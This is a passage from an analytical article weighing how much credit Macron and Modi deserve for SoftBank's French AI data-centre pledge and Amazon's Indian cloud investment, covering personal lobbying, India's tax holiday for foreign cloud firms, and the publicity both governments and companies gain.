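Son did give a head of state that kind of credit, telling the French newspaper La Tribune that he was "very impressed" by Macron's personal commitment to France's economic success (Berthelot, 2026, *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers*). Berthelot wrote that company leaders often approached Son about investments, but a direct approach from a head of state intrigued him, and he began to study the idea seriously.

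According to Νιάκα, Son also said that Macron asked for a meeting two months before the announcement and stayed in touch, including by text message, while they settled the details. Macron's main selling point was France's supply of electricity, most of it nuclear. The Star's *France gets US$108bil in investment pledges* (2026) said Macron "personally negotiated" the deal on his trip to Japan.

| Question | SoftBank in France | Amazon in India |
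|---|---|---|
| Who approached whom? | Macron approached Son | Not public |
| How did the investor explain the decision? | Son praised Macron's personal commitment | Jassy cited strong demand |
| What did the state offer? | 3 gigawatts of power for the project | No specific offer known; the tax holiday is open to other foreign cloud companies |
| Had the company invested there before? | Its investments were mainly in the United States, Japan and Asia | About $40 billion since 2010, by Amazon's count |

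The last row may matter most. SoftBank was considering a large project in a country where it had done relatively little, so an invitation from the president could make a real difference. Amazon already had two cloud regions in India, thousands of business customers and staff to plan further expansion, so it would have reviewed its capacity there even without Modi's interest.

Even the French evidence has limits. Son needs the French state's help with power and permits, which gives him a reason to flatter Macron. He was also planning enormous data centre projects elsewhere, including 10 gigawatts in Ohio, so Macron probably influenced where SoftBank would build more than whether it would. The €75 billion is also a maximum, of which the first phase is €45 billion. Berthelot noted doubts about whether Son could finance all his AI plans.

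### Whether government policy attracted the money

Modi has a stronger claim to credit for his government's tax policy than for personally persuading Amazon to invest. The February budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday, and Amazon pledged an extra $13 billion less than five months later. Its December pledge, made before the budget, probably included little or no new cloud money. This timing is consistent with the tax holiday having encouraged Amazon to build more.

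Amazon's planned spending offers some further support. Between December and June, its cloud and AI plan for India grew 2.6-fold, from about $8 billion to $21 billion. At that point, the company expected its worldwide capital spending in 2026 to be about 1.6 times the 2025 total. The Indian plan therefore seems to have grown faster than Amazon's overall capital spending, which suggests that something specific to India had changed.

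However, that comparison sets a five-year plan against a single year. And if the December pledge contained no new cloud money, Amazon had not updated its Indian cloud plan since before the boom in AI spending. A large increase was overdue, and AWS's growing Indian sales would help to justify it even without a tax change. The tax holiday probably made Amazon somewhat more willing to invest, but nobody outside the company can say how much of the $13 billion depended on it.

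Modi also shares the credit for policy with the Indian states, which help data centre companies with land and local permits. Some of the most practical government help for Amazon's expansion came from Telangana, where AWS dealt with Revanth Reddy, a member of Congress, the main national opposition party.

The Next Web's article gives a good example of why policy matters, though the outlet did not use it to make that point. In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data centre project in Britain, citing electricity prices roughly four times those in the United States and unresolved questions about AI and copyright. A prime minister cannot fix either problem by winning over a chief executive.

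### What both sides gain from such meetings

Modi's clearest contribution was to give Amazon a prominent occasion to announce the investment. Jassy had announced the expansion of Amazon Now without Modi the day before. Amazon published the larger announcement on the day Jassy met Modi, though it could have issued a press release at any time. The meeting drew more attention to the investment and let both men present it as a shared success.

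Modi used his post to advertise India to other companies, writing that Amazon's investment showed "growing interest across the world" in the country. Such publicity costs a government almost nothing, and it is a reasonable tactic because investors look at where their competitors are investing. The larger total serves that purpose better than the $13 billion, which may be why he chose it.

Macron has done much the same. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, called France's pitch "built on other people's billions". SoftBank's project could make up about 80% of the €93 billion in pledges that France announced at its investment summit this year. Macron could present the full sum immediately, but SoftBank does not expect to finish even the first phase until 2031.

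Companies gain standing and access when national leaders welcome them. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reported that the heads of American AI companies sat with world leaders at the G7 summit in June and that the leaders treated them as peers. Amazon has more ordinary needs in India, where the national government sets the rules on holding inventory and taxing data centres. It has also faced a competition investigation there and a minister's public attack on its losses. A warm welcome from the prime minister makes Amazon look like a partner in India's development, which helps when officials have discretion, though it does not bind any regulator.

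In July, India relaxed its inventory rules for exports, which also benefits Amazon. But the timing alone is not evidence of a deal, and Amazon's competitors can use the new rule too.

Amazon also describes its plans in terms that the government likes. In its 2026 announcement, it returns to subjects that Jassy and Modi discussed in 2023, such as jobs, exports and small businesses, and describes its targets as "in line with the government priorities". Modi's influence on this language seems clearer than his influence on the money, though Amazon had been promising jobs and help for small businesses since at least 2020.

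A public meeting makes a pledge slightly harder to abandon. Jassy would be embarrassed to cut the plan after announcing it to the prime minister, and he might need the Indian government's goodwill at the time. But Modi would share some of the embarrassment, so his government would have little reason to draw attention to a shortfall.
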